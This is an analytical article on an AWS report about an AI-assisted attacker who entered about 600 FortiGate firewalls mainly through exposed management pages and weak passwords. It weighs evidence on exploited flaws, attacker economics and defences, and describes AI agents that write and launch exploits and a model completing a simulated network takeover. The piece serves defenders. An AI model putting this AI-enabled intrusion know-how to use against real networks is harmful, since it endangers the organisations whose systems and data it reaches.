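AWS recommends immutable backups. Under Omdia's strict definition, according to SecurityBrief Asia, nobody can modify or delete the data, including an attacker who has the company's credentials. If a company also keeps these copies separate from its main network, an intruder who takes over the Veeam server can't destroy them. The company can then restore its data without paying for a decryption key, provided the copies are recent and complete.

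Immutable copies stop an intruder from changing old data, but the Veeam server still holds the passwords it needs to make the next backup. An intruder who reads them can use them elsewhere. Companies need other measures to prevent that, such as keeping the server away from ordinary VPN users and giving each backup account only the permissions it needs. After a break-in, they also have to change every password the server held, even if all the backups are intact.

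## What "no vulnerability was exploited" means

AWS reported that "no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities was observed" and that the campaign succeeded through exposed management ports and weak credentials. The first claim covers any software flaw, old or new, but only in FortiGates, so it doesn't apply to attacks on Veeam or other products. It is also limited to what Amazon's analysts saw. AWS did not qualify the second claim this way, and many readers will conclude from it that the attackers used passwords to get into all 600 firewalls.

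Amazon's post also mentions scanning for "vulnerable appliances" and lists one of the attacker's addresses as used for "scanning and exploitation operations". Neither phrase contradicts the claim that no vulnerability was exploited. Security writers often call a device with a weak password vulnerable, and Moses writes of "exploiting" exposed ports and weak credentials.

### Flaws, settings and passwords

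A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch. Puglia (2026) reported in *Fortinet SSO Bypass* that in January 2026, attackers were using a flaw in Fortinet's single sign-on to get into firewalls while the company was still working on a fix. Owners could not protect themselves by keeping their software up to date.

A known vulnerability is a publicly documented flaw. It usually has a patch, so attackers depend on owners who have not installed it. In January 2026, Fortinet patched CVE-2025-25249, a flaw that lets someone without a login run code on its products. *Fortinet Code Execution Flaw Exploited in PivotC2 RAT Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting it by September.

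An insecure setting is one where the software works as its maker intended but the owner has configured it in a risky way, such as letting a management page accept logins from anywhere. A weak password is easy for an attacker to guess, such as a common word on an account called "admin". Patches don't fix either problem, and the attacker Amazon described needed both.

### How good the evidence is

Amazon's claim depends partly on the attacker's tools, which searched for management pages and then tried commonly reused credentials. This is good evidence that the attacker had a password-based method, but it does not show how the attacker entered each of the 600 firewalls. Amazon does not mention a log that matches every firewall with the password used to enter it, although one may exist.

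The claim also requires that the attacker's files show no exploit used on a FortiGate. The exposed server held exploit code, but CyberInsider does not say which products it was for. Amazon names three flaws from the attacker's notes, two in Veeam's software and one in QNAP's, and adds "among others", so the public can't check the full list. Amazon's analysts could, and they would have had little reason to leave out a working FortiGate exploit because it would have been one of their most important findings.

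The attacker also recorded failures in some detail, including patched services, closed ports and flaws that did not apply to the target's operating system. An attacker who recorded so many failed exploits would probably have recorded a successful one too.

Finally, the files have to cover enough of the campaign. Amazon says the files gave it "comprehensive visibility" into the attacker's methods, but the attacker used at least two internet addresses and could have deleted files or kept some elsewhere.

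A rough calculation shows how much the lack of evidence can prove. Suppose that each break-in through a flaw had a 30% chance of leaving a recognisable trace on the server. The chance of finding no trace would be:

- after one such break-in: 0.7, or 70%
- after ten: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

The files are therefore fairly strong evidence that the attacker did not regularly use flaws to enter FortiGates, but weak evidence that the attacker never did so. The calculation also assumes that the traces are independent, but if the attacker ran exploits from another computer, the server might have none of them.

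The attacker's limited skill is only modest evidence that no vulnerability was exploited. Working exploit code for some FortiGate flaws is public, and using it on an exposed firewall can be a simple automated attack.

### Three difficult cases

The most direct problem for Amazon's wording is that the attacker probably decrypted stolen passwords. If the attacker used the fixed encryption key in older FortiGates, which is a known vulnerability (CVE-2019-6693), the statement that nobody exploited a FortiGate vulnerability is literally false. However, the attacker could decrypt the passwords only after getting into the firewall and copying its configuration. Amazon describes the decryption scripts in the same post, so it presumably meant the statement to cover only how the attacker got in.

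A flaw may have contributed to a break-in even if this attacker never exploited one. At the industrial gas company, for example, nobody has established who created the "Technical_support" account. If the company did, the case fits Amazon's description well. If an earlier intruder used a flaw to create it, this attacker still only logged in, but a timely patch could have prevented both break-ins. The same applies to any password the attacker took from an older leak.

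The attacker's attempts to exploit flaws in Veeam and QNAP products don't contradict a claim limited to FortiGates, but they show that the attacker did not avoid software flaws altogether. Most of those attempts failed, though Amazon's account does not rule out a few successes.

A narrower version of the claim holds in all three cases. Amazon found no sign that the attacker first entered any FortiGate through a software flaw, and the attacker very probably used passwords to get into most of the 600. This narrower claim does not cover how those passwords became known or what the attacker exploited after logging in.

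### Attacks that did use FortiGate flaws

A flaw can cause harm long after the original theft, as Belsen Group's leak of 15,000 FortiGate configurations shows. Rapid7 did not link the data to a particular flaw when the group published it on 15 January 2025, but Help Net Security later reported that the thieves had exploited vulnerabilities in the firewalls' operating system. By then the passwords were about three years old, but patching alone would not have changed them.

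Fortinet disclosed another flaw, CVE-2024-55591 (advisory FG-IR-24-535), in the week of the leak, and Rapid7 treated the two events as separate. It lets an attacker skip the login and gain "super admin" rights, which give full control of the firewall. Kroll's *Fortinet Discloses Active Exploitation of Critical Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2025) describes attackers who used exposed management interfaces to create their own administrator accounts, change SSL-VPN settings and steal credentials for the Windows network. Once the attacker is inside, a break-in through a flaw can therefore look much like the one Amazon described.

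The same flaw was no longer a zero-day when DarkLunnen used it. DarkLunnen is Group-IB's name for the Russian-speaking attacker whose server it found in July 2026. Group-IB published its account as *Inside The Server: 14 Months of Offensive Cyber Operations Targeting Europe*. According to IntelFusions, DarkLunnen adapted a public demonstration exploit from the security company watchTowr to attack many firewalls automatically. When an attack succeeded, the program created a super-admin account called "service".

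DarkLunnen's lists flagged about 600 FortiGates in Turkey as vulnerable, including some at hospitals and municipalities. This number happens to match Amazon's, but Amazon counted firewalls that the attacker it reported on had entered. The best evidence of a successful break-in by DarkLunnen is the stolen configuration from the Romanian organisation. Its header names the user "service", which is the account the exploit creates, so the file was probably obtained through the exploit.

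DarkLunnen's server also gives some idea of what a campaign that exploits a flaw leaves behind. Group-IB recovered only a fraction of the files, but they included the exploit, lists of vulnerable firewalls and a configuration probably stolen using the exploit. Amazon reports nothing similar for FortiGates from its attacker's server. This makes Amazon's claim more credible, although one comparison can't show how often such traces survive.

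CVE-2026-24858, a FortiCloud flaw from January 2026, is the most plausible alternative way into some of the 600 firewalls in Amazon's report, because attackers were using it during the campaign. WASOC's *Administrative FortiCloud SSO Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from Western Australia's government, says the flaw let someone with a FortiCloud account and one registered device log in to other customers' devices that had FortiCloud single sign-on switched on.

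Fortinet had already disclosed two related flaws in December 2025. Some customers then saw unexpected logins on devices with the latest release, which suggested a new method of attack, according to Decipher's *Fortinet Warns of Critical Flaw After FortiCloud SSO Exploitation* (2026). The main events followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The attacker's addresses first appear in Amazon's records |
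| Mid-January | Attackers begin exploiting CVE-2026-24858 |
| 22 January | Fortinet blocks two malicious FortiCloud accounts and says it is working on a fix |
| 27 January | Fortinet publishes its advisory, and CISA adds the flaw to its list |
| 18 February | Amazon's record of the campaign ends |

The dates for the start of exploitation and the blocked accounts come from the security company Avertium. *Fortinet Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*, from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), cites Fortinet's advisory as FG-IR-26-060. It also shows that the flaw affected every 7.0 and 7.2 release of FortiProxy, a related Fortinet product.

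This flaw is very unlikely to explain most of the campaign, though an attacker with little skill might well have been able to use it. From 27 January, FortiCloud sign-on worked only for customers who had installed an update, and the campaign continued for another three weeks. The Stack reports that the attacks Fortinet described came from two FortiCloud accounts, which nobody has publicly linked to Amazon's attacker. A FortiGate's logs normally distinguish a cloud sign-on from a password login, so the victims' logs could show whether the flaw explains any of the 600.

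Attackers with more resources also continue to use flaws. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Exploited Fortinet Bug Linked to Stealthy FortiGate Implant in Telecom Hack* that state-sponsored attackers had exploited Fortinet vulnerabilities to install hidden software called PeerStitch at a telecom company.

### What a patch does not fix

An owner needs different defences against passwords and flaws. The table shows which steps would keep an attacker from taking over a firewall through its management page:

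| Step | Guessed password | Password stolen earlier | Login bypass with a patch | Login bypass without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the latest update | No | No | Yes | No |
| Set a new, strong password | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Require MFA for every administrator | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Limit the page to known addresses | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The last step is the most widely useful because an attacker who can't reach the page can't guess a password there or exploit a flaw in it. CERT.at notes that after the single sign-on attacks, Fortinet recommended a "local-in policy", a rule that controls traffic to the firewall itself. But a stolen VPN password can still be useful to an attacker with such a rule in place.

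An owner who discovers a break-in may have to deal with both a software flaw and compromised credentials. A patch for CVE-2024-55591 closes the flaw, but does not delete an account called "service" or change the passwords in a configuration the intruder has already copied. CERT.at's advice on the single sign-on attacks therefore includes changing the credentials as well as updating the firewall.

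It is safer for the owner to close the management page, install the update and remove unknown accounts before changing the passwords. If the flaw is still unpatched or the intruder still has an account when the passwords are changed, the intruder may be able to export the configuration again and recover the new ones.

Amazon lists patch management among the most effective defences, even though it saw no FortiGate exploit in this campaign. The advice is reasonable because other attackers use FortiGate flaws, and patches stopped some of this attacker's attempts on other products.

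### How Fortinet and the press responded

Fortinet does not appear to have commented publicly on Amazon's account. CRN asked the company for comment but had received no answer by the time it published its article. Amazon's explanation is fairly convenient for Fortinet because it attributes the break-ins to customers' passwords and settings rather than to faulty software. Confirmation from Fortinet would still be useful if it included evidence from customers' firewalls, such as login records for the two addresses that Amazon published.

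Some news outlets preserved Amazon's qualification. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the whole sentence, and CRN kept the word "observed". Bloomberg wrote of "weak security measures" and gave simple sign-in credentials as an example.

Others turned a lack of evidence into a definite statement. Analytics Insight's *Amazon Threat Intelligence Report* quoted Moses as saying that no FortiGate software vulnerabilities "were exploited". eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit* said the attacker had compromised the firewalls "without exploiting specific software vulnerabilities". Both are probably right about most of the firewalls, but Amazon said only that it had seen no evidence of exploitation.

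Several articles instead said only that the attacker exploited no new flaws. Williams wrote that the attacker did not use zero-days, and CyberInsider wrote that they did not exploit "new FortiGate vulnerabilities". Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* ruled out only "previously unknown vulnerabilities". Amazon had also reported no sign that known FortiGate flaws were exploited.

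TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls* made clear that the attacker got in using passwords, but said the attacker had tried "countless combinations", which goes beyond Amazon's account.

The attacker could have logged in to a fully updated firewall if it had an exposed management page, a common password and no second factor. Firewall owners who read only the narrower wording, that the attacker used no zero-day, may miss this and assume that the attacker relied on old flaws and that a fully updated firewall was safe.

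## Why the attacker left hardened systems alone

A hardened system has patches, closed ports, access limits or strong logins that leave no easy way in. According to Amazon, the attacker tended to give up on such systems and move on to easier ones. Moses took this as a sign of limited skill, but a capable criminal with thousands of other networks to try might have done the same.

### The failures in the attacker's notes

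Most of the failures that AWS found in the attacker's notes happened because services were patched, ports were closed or the flaws the attacker tried to exploit didn't apply to the target's operating system.

None of these failures is evidence of low skill by itself. An exploit for a patched flaw fails no matter who runs it, and nobody can attack a service they can't reach. A better attacker would have responded differently, for example by finding another flaw or making better use of a stolen login.

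The attempt on QNAP storage devices is an example. CVE-2019-7192, the flaw in QNAP's Photo Station application, lets a remote attacker gain unauthorised access to the device. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-7192* (2019) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 June 2022 (DKCERT, *fkie_cve-2019-7192*, 2019) and classed attacks on it as automatable (CIRCL, *CVE-2019-7192 (GCVE-0-2019-7192)*, 2019). An attacker therefore needs little skill to use it on a vulnerable device.

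Devices vulnerable to the QNAP Photo Station flaw are hard to find. On version 4.4.1 of QNAP's operating system, the flaw affects only Photo Station releases before 6.0.3, and on versions 4.3.4 to 4.4.0, only those before 5.7.10. It had been public for more than six years when the campaign began. Amazon doesn't say how many QNAP devices the attacker tried or what happened, but it mentions the flaw in its account of the attacker's limited success.

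The attacker tried recent flaws as well as old ones. Ampcus Cyber lists CVE-2025-33073, which concerns SMB, and CVE-2026-24061, which the attacker may have aimed at biometric devices made by ZKSoftware. Because the second flaw has a 2026 number, it was probably at most seven weeks old when the campaign ended. The attacker seems to have kept up with new flaws, perhaps with a language model's help, but to have had little success with them.

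The failure described in most detail involved one confirmed victim. In a final assessment, the attacker described the victim's key systems as "well-protected" and found "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". A language model may have written this assessment from scan results, since AI helped with the attacker's reports. It probably means that the scan found no known flaws. Such a scan would not reveal a weak password or an employee's account with too many permissions, so a more patient intruder might still have found a way in.

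### Failing at the firewall and failing inside

Moses's statement that the attacker moved on from "hardened environments" could mean either that the attacker never got into the firewall or that they got in and reached the internal network but could go no further.

| | Never got into the firewall | Got in but went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Usual obstacle | Closed management page, strong password or second factor | Patched services, closed ports or limited permissions |
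| Cost to the attacker | A few seconds of a program's time | Probably hours of a person's time |
| What the attacker kept | Nothing | The configuration file, its logins and a map of the network |

Moving on from a failed login hardly involves a decision. The program tries its passwords and, if they are all rejected, goes to the next address, so the attacker may never learn whose firewall it was. The failures that AWS describes in detail happened after the attacker had already gotten in, so they do little to explain why the attacker's passwords failed on most exposed firewalls.

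Press accounts tend to blur the difference between keeping the attacker out of a network and stopping the attacker once inside. CRN quoted Moses's sentence without making this distinction. The Hacker News wrote that the attacker chose "to drop the target altogether", which sounds as though the hardened organisations had escaped a breach. It also listed the absence of exploitable flaws as a general reason for the failures, although the words Amazon quoted were about a single victim. The attacker had already breached that organisation but then failed to compromise its key systems.

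### Amazon's explanation: lack of skill

Amazon judged the attacker's skill by how they handled failure. The language models produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan. According to AWS, they could not compile custom exploits from source code into working programs, debug failed attacks or improvise when standard methods didn't work. The AI-written scanning tool also broke down in unusual cases.

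This is better evidence of the attacker's skill than the number of techniques the attacker used. Among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). Anthropic concluded that AI can now do work inside a network that used to require technical knowledge, so a long list of techniques may reflect the model's abilities more than the user's.

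The attacker didn't always leave at the first obstacle, however. In at least one case, they gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked for a way into systems that their existing tools could not reach. Amazon does not say how that attempt ended.

### When staying is worth the time

An attacker who wants money also has to consider what else they could do with their time. Suppose that getting further into a network would bring in *V* dollars, that the chance of success is *p*, and that the attempt would take *t* hours. If fresh targets earn the attacker *r* dollars an hour on average, staying makes sense only while:

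p × V / t > r

The rule excludes hours the attacker has already spent on a target, because leaving won't bring them back. It assumes that the attacker has other targets and can't work on them all at once.

These figures are invented. A beginner has a 5% chance of making $4,000 from a fresh target in one hour, and an expert has a 15% chance. In a hardened network, the beginner has a 10% chance of success after 40 hours, and the expert has a 40% chance after 20.

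| | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh targets | $200 an hour | $600 an hour |
| Hardened network worth $10,000 | $25 an hour | $200 an hour |
| Hardened network worth $50,000 | $125 an hour | $1,000 an hour |
| Value at which staying begins to pay | $80,000 | $30,000 |

The expert and the beginner should both leave the $10,000 network. The expert would do eight times better there than the beginner, but would also make more from easy targets. Only the expert should stay in the $50,000 network. Leaving a hardened network is therefore weak evidence of low skill unless the network was clearly valuable.

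The attacker in Amazon's report had plenty of other targets, since CyberInsider mentions thousands of stolen configurations. The AI-generated attack plans included estimates of *p* and *t*, but nobody has shown that the estimates were accurate or that the attacker used them to decide when to abandon a target.

Lack of skill and economics are compatible explanations, since a less skilled attacker has a lower *p* and a higher *t*. Amazon's direct observations are convincing evidence that many attacks failed for lack of skill. Economics may better explain why the attacker didn't spend weeks learning how to make them work. Amazon hasn't published records of the hours spent on each victim, which would help separate the two explanations. If the attacker stayed much longer in the networks of rich companies, that would suggest they were weighing how much money they could make.

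### Herley and Florêncio on mass attacks

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied this trade-off in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which separates attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, the cost grows much more slowly than the number of people reached. For example, sending ten million spam emails costs little more than sending five million. In a non-scalable attack, each victim takes individual work, so twice as many victims cost twice as much.

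An attacker's reward is:

R = N × Y × V

where *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* the share of attacks that succeed and *V* the average value of a success. Someone who works on victims individually reaches far fewer of them, so they need a much higher success rate, much richer victims or both.

Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim could reach just 386 people for the same money. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. A higher success rate alone doesn't come close to making up for this. In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of personalised phishing messages worked, compared with 16% of generic ones, or 4.5 times the success rate. The targeted attacker therefore has to identify unusually valuable victims in advance.

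An attacker can try passwords on many firewalls with little extra work for each one, but getting around a particular company's defences has usually required somebody to study its network. An attacker who relies on scale is therefore likely to stop roughly where that individual work begins, which is what Amazon observed.

Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio extended the argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Someone attacking millions of people has to make a profit across all of them, so he may not look for each user's weakest point, though people who give security advice often assume he will. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Attackers therefore leave many bad security habits unexploited.

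This should not reassure the owner of an exposed firewall, because a program can easily discover a weak password by trying it. Weak firewall passwords are therefore among the bad habits that mass attackers can profitably exploit.

The theory fits company networks less well than personal accounts. Herley and Florêncio were writing mainly about ordinary internet users, most of whom have little that a criminal can turn into cash. A company may pay a large ransom, so it is more likely than an individual to be worth several hours' work. The attacker still has to identify which companies are worth it. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker needs a clue that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A stolen configuration file can help because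 it reveals the network's size and layout before the attacker spends much time on it.

### Does basic hardening protect an organisation?

Amazon concluded that strong security fundamentals are powerful defences against attackers who depend on AI. Its case can be set out as four premises:

1. The attacker's methods worked mainly against simple, well-known weaknesses. The recorded failures support this well.
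2. Basic hardening removes those weaknesses. This is largely true, but only if it covers every important system. A patched file server is little help if the domain administrator has a weak password.
3. When standard methods failed, the attacker rarely found another way. Amazon reports this as a pattern, but has published details of very few cases.
4. Easier victims were available elsewhere. This is almost certain, given the number of exposed firewalls.

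If all four are true, a well-hardened organisation would probably have avoided serious harm from this attacker. The argument is strongest for the firewall, because an attacker who can't reach the management page can't log in with a guessed password, regardless of their skill, patience or other targets. Inside the network, the organisation's safety depends more on the attacker deciding to leave.

The small number of documented victims limits what anyone can conclude about the attacker's decision to leave hardened systems alone. Amazon quotes the final assessment of only one victim. Even ten documented failures in ten hardened networks would leave much uncertainty, because an attacker with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. The attacker may also have written less about networks they abandoned quickly.

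Even if the attacker gives up, the victim still has to replace the passwords and keys in any stolen configuration.

The attacker could also have sold the access to someone more capable. The FortiBleed group, for example, had specialists in exploit development, infrastructure and scripting, according to SOCRadar. Such a group might succeed in a network where a beginner had failed.

The possibility of a sale also changes the stopping rule. If the attacker can sell the access for *S* dollars now, or for the same price after a failed attempt, the extra money from a success is only *V* − *S*. Staying pays if:

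p × (V − S) / t > r

A good resale price therefore makes the first attacker more likely to leave, but leaves the victim in more danger.

Hardening may also protect each organisation less if everyone does it. In the invented example, the beginner leaves the $10,000 hardened network because attacking it would earn only $25 an hour, compared with $200 elsewhere. If so many owners secured their firewalls that attacking a new target earned only $20 an hour, the hardened network would become the better choice. But the beginner would then earn an eighth as much as before, and might give up altogether. Widespread hardening could therefore reduce the number of attacks while making the remaining attackers more persistent.

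### How other attackers chose victims in 2026

The operator of the Bissa scanner also chose targets indiscriminately at first, but became much more selective after breaking into systems. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server with more than 13,000 files, which investigators connected to an operator using the name "Dr. Tube". The scanner looked for React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in web applications. It could scan millions of targets, and its logs contained more than 900 confirmed successes. Even if it had checked only a million targets, its success rate would be about 0.09%.

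For each success, the program sent the operator a one-line Telegram message with the victim's identity, the level of access gained, details of the victim's cloud systems and the secrets that could be stolen. The operator could judge a victim's value within seconds and put more work into those that seemed worth it, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The FortiBleed group similarly sorted its victims by revenue. Amazon does not describe its attacker choosing victims by value. The attacker seems to have been guided more by how easy a network was to compromise.

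The Bissa operator also used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to investigate why the scanner was missing targets. Amazon said the FortiGate attacker couldn't do this kind of debugging. The DFIR Report credits the Bissa operator with technical competence, so the difference may have been the operators' skill rather than the model. The Bissa operator's methods had limits too. The scanner included a module for a flaw in a WordPress plugin, but investigators found no evidence that it had worked.

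Spies often can't replace one target with another. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified a group linked to the Russian state that had targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. An intruder who wants one ministry's documents gains nothing by entering an unrelated company with weaker security, so the ministry can't count on its defences to make the intruder go elsewhere.

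### Whether stronger models remove the obstacles

Amazon's assessment applies to one attacker using the models available in January and February 2026. By autumn, there was good evidence that AI could do some of the troubleshooting this attacker had struggled with.

In the second quarter of 2026, the security company Mandiant investigated an attacker who used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous operation when it described the case in September.

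Two months later, Google reported a system called exploit_agent that compares an application's code before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the server where Google's researchers found it. An attacker with such a system no longer has to know how to write or debug an exploit for every flaw. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI also warned that ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

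These tools still depend heavily on weaknesses the owner could have fixed. An exploit built from a patch works only on systems without that patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying the frameworks exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities". The frameworks adjust their tactics when an attempt fails, but Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

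An agent framework is not enough to get past hardened systems either. Google's November list of tools includes CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike, which researchers had already linked to the attacker in Amazon's report. The attacker had access to both and still failed repeatedly, though the tools and the models behind them may have improved a great deal since then.

In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. These results show that a model can complete a long attack when a route exists, but not how often a well-hardened network has such a route.

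Criminals may not have had models this strong. In the cases covered by Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, hackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos.

Faster AI alone wouldn't necessarily make an attacker stay longer in a hardened network. If it halves the time needed for both hard and easy targets, the return per hour doubles for each, and the easy ones remain the better choice. Running many agents at once makes a bigger difference, because the attacker can leave one agent working on a difficult network while others look for new victims. Persistence then takes more computing time but doesn't delay other attacks. A 10% chance of gaining $10,000 is worth $1,000 on average, so an attacker could profit from such attempts if each cost $100 to run.

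Some attackers don't pay for the computing. Mandiant found criminals using stolen access to companies' AI accounts, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, Help Net Security reports. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) raises the possibility that cheap agents could bring many more organisations within reach. In the attack that prompted the article, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the intruders took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. The attack lasted about 34 hours, according to the Tribune, or roughly ten minutes per customer. But the attackers reached all of these customers through one provider, which is not the same as breaking into 200 hardened networks.

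Persistent agents also give defenders more chances to notice them. Google found that the current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces. An agent that spends days trying different attacks on one network may be cheap to run, but an alert defender can cut off its access before it succeeds.

No public account from late 2026 describes what one of these agents did against a network like the one Amazon's attacker called "well-protected". In its November report, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months. Until investigators publish such cases, owners can reasonably expect patches and closed ports to keep stopping many attacks, but they can no longer safely assume that an unskilled attacker will give up when the first exploit fails.
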